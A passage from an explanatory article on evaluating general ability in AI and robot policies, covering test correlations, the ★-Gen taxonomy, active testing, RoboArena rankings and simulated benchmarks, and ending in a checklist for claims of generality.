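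The comparison gives businesses a good reason to test a model on their own work before buying it, but it is weaker evidence that models have no general ability. People may prefer an answer for its tone or length, so a gap between puzzle scores and votes could arise even if one ability produced all correct answers. Dhar and colleagues also define generality in two ways. They first call it average performance over a range of tasks, then reject averages because two systems with the same average can fail at very different things.

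The correlation between tests also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose one small model scores 20 on a puzzle test and 30 on an office test, and another scores 30 and 20. Two large models score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. Across all four, the correlation is about 0.95, so a statistician would find one main factor. Yet within each pair, the model that is better at puzzles is worse at office work.

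A sample that mixes small models with large ones, or old with new, will tend to produce a single factor in the test scores. Much of that factor may reflect how much data and computing power the developers used. It helps to predict how next year's models will compare with this year's, but it may be useless to a buyer choosing between two of the latest models. A sample of closely matched models, by contrast, leaves out most of the variation that a common factor would explain. Neither sample shows whether a single mechanism inside each model is responsible for its scores.

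The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think that people, animals and AI systems can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they imagine someone who lists every type of mental task, weights them and gives a system an overall intelligence of 3.56. Another equally reasonable list and set of weights would produce a very different number. They call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that are unfamiliar in people. An image classifier may be reliable in a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People also make errors, such as falling for optical illusions, that might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't make them.

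Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept some comparisons, such as that chess programs are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. They also say that a single scale discards more information when different abilities are more weakly correlated. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much an overall score leaves out, and the answer may differ between language models and robots.

### Changing a robot's surroundings

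Testing a robot involves choosing its surroundings as well as its tasks. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) classify the possible changes in a scheme called ★-Gen. They start with a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and change one thing. The change may affect what the robot sees, the instruction it receives, the movement it has to make, or any combination of these. This gives seven categories, which are divided into 22 kinds of change. A differently coloured plate changes only what the robot sees. "Put the orange object on the plate" changes only the instruction, and a heavier carrot changes only the movement. Replacing the carrot with a courgette changes all three.

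The first experiment tested three openly available models on four base tasks and 55 altered versions. Each model attempted each task and version five times, for 885 trials in total. All three models struggled with most kinds of change. They were surprisingly weak on reworded instructions and on questions such as which object is in the sink, even though each contained a language model.

The models generally performed better with changes in appearance than with changes that required new movements, except when the camera was moved. A policy that has learned to connect places in the picture with movements of the arm may reach for the wrong spot when the picture shifts, even though the carrot hasn't moved. For one model, training on a much larger and more varied collection of robot data raised average success from 22% to 48% when a change affected both appearance and movement. The extra data made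 no significant difference when the camera was moved or when objects had a new size or shape.

Gao and colleagues then tested three models on 17 harder tasks, such as folding a dress, with 68 alterations and 390 trials. The best model, from Google DeepMind, could still follow an instruction in another language, which the other two almost always failed to do. The whole study, including further tests of how to build such models, took more than 1,600 trials.

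They also checked whether models that handled one kind of change well handled others well. The average correlation across models was 0.84 among purely visual changes, but 0.02 between categories of change. Knowing that a robot copes with new colours therefore did not help predict whether it would cope with new movements. Even among different changes to the instruction, the correlation was −0.07. This is the kind of unevenness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, though correlations from only a handful of models are very uncertain.

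★-Gen's main limitation is that it changes one thing at a time, whereas in a new kitchen nearly everything changes at once. Testing every combination is impractical. Even if each of the 22 kinds of change could only be present or absent, there would be about 4.2 million combinations, and testing each for one minute would take about eight years of continuous testing for a single base task.

### Choosing trials carefully

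In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm running the model π0 on every workable combination of just three factors, with up to 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. The arm had to pick up a block, set a cup upright, and take the lid off a pot and put a block in it. This took 2,331 trials of about a minute each.

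The object's position affected the score most, then the camera's position, then the table's height. This ranking depends on how much the researchers changed each one. They moved the object about six inches into parts of the table that the training had not covered, moved the camera about two and a half feet, and changed the table's height by one inch. Raising the table by a foot might have affected the score most.

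When Liao and colleagues changed two factors together, performance fell by roughly the sum of the falls from changing each separately. If that holds more widely, researchers can use results from single changes, such as those in ★-Gen, to predict how well a robot will perform in a new kitchen. So far the evidence covers three factors, three tasks and one model.

With the complete results, the researchers could work out how few trials would have been enough. In *active testing*, a statistical model predicts the robot's score in untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The examiner starts with 30 random trials, then repeatedly runs the trial expected to give the model the most information. With a budget of 100 trials, active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach the same accuracy. The method covers only the factors on the examiner's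 list, so it won't reveal that the robot fails in bright sunlight if nobody has included sunlight.

### Letting examiners choose the tasks

RoboArena has no fixed list at all. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, asked people at seven universities to test robot policies on whatever tasks and in whatever scenes they liked. Each tester received two policies without knowing which they were, ran both from the same starting position and said which did better. A ranking formula then combined the results. In its simplest form, each policy has an ability θ, and the chance that policy A beats policy B is:

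P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A policy whose ability is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of winning. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of different types of task, because a policy may do better than another on some types and worse on others.

To check the ranking, the researchers had testers score the five remaining policies on the same task after each comparison of two. Scoring all seven policies in 612 comparisons took 4,284 trials. The ranking from the pairs alone matched the ranking from all the trials better than a conventional test did, in which each policy made 44 attempts spread over 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

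The check favours RoboArena because the pairs and the full set of trials came from the same tasks, while the conventional test used different ones. It still shows that a short fixed list can be a poor guide to how policies will perform on the wider range of tasks people think of, but not that this wider range is the right one. The academic testers unintentionally decided how much weight each type of task had. If half of them had happened to ask the robots to open drawers, a policy that specialised in drawers would have ranked higher.

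A ranking also doesn't show how well any policy performs. The top policy might fail at most tasks and still rank above six others that fail at more. Because testers can change everything between comparisons, RoboArena can't easily isolate the effect of a single factor, such as the camera. Atreya and colleagues recommend using it alongside tests that isolate such factors.

### Testing in simulation

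Simulation allows far more combinations to be tested, but the results are useful only if they predict what real robots do. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robot maker X Square Robot, describes a simulated test with 44 tasks and reports on ten types of capability, including memory, tool use and coordinating two arms. The hardest tasks include stacking 15 blocks and solving a five-layer Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 31 moves.

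For a model trained only on real data, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.84. By the usual calculation, the simulated scores account for about 70% of the variation in the real ones. The simulated scores could still be consistently higher or lower than the real ones. If a simulator doubled every robot's success rate, the correlation would be perfect, but a buyer who relied on the simulated figures would expect the robots to succeed twice as often as they do.

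X Square Robot tried to prevent developers from training for the test. The training data come from one standard setting, and the simulator can keep generating new combinations of objects, layouts and instructions for the test. The best of four policies succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those in its training and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. However, what counts as unfamiliar depends on the task. The company may vary the scene, the objects, the instruction, the gripper, the camera and the table height in tests of generalisation, but it varies only the appearance in tests of precise movement. The drop of nearly 20 percentage points is therefore an average over the kinds of novelty that the company chose.

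### What a claim of generality should state

The buyer of a robot that can "do anything" could ask the seller to put five things in writing:

- The tasks, and the settings in which the robot has to do them. "Housework" is too vague, but "making beds and folding towels in homes it has never visited" is something a buyer can check.
- The weight of each task in the overall score. As Majumdar's fragility theorem illustrates, a robot that only just passes can fail after a small change in the mix.
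- The resources, including time, money, number of attempts, memory, tools and any help from a person.
- Prior exposure, meaning what the system trained on, how closely that resembled the test and whether its developers had seen the test tasks.
- The worst results as well as the average. A robot that never fails at nine chores and always fails at the tenth averages 90%, and the tenth may be turning off the stove.
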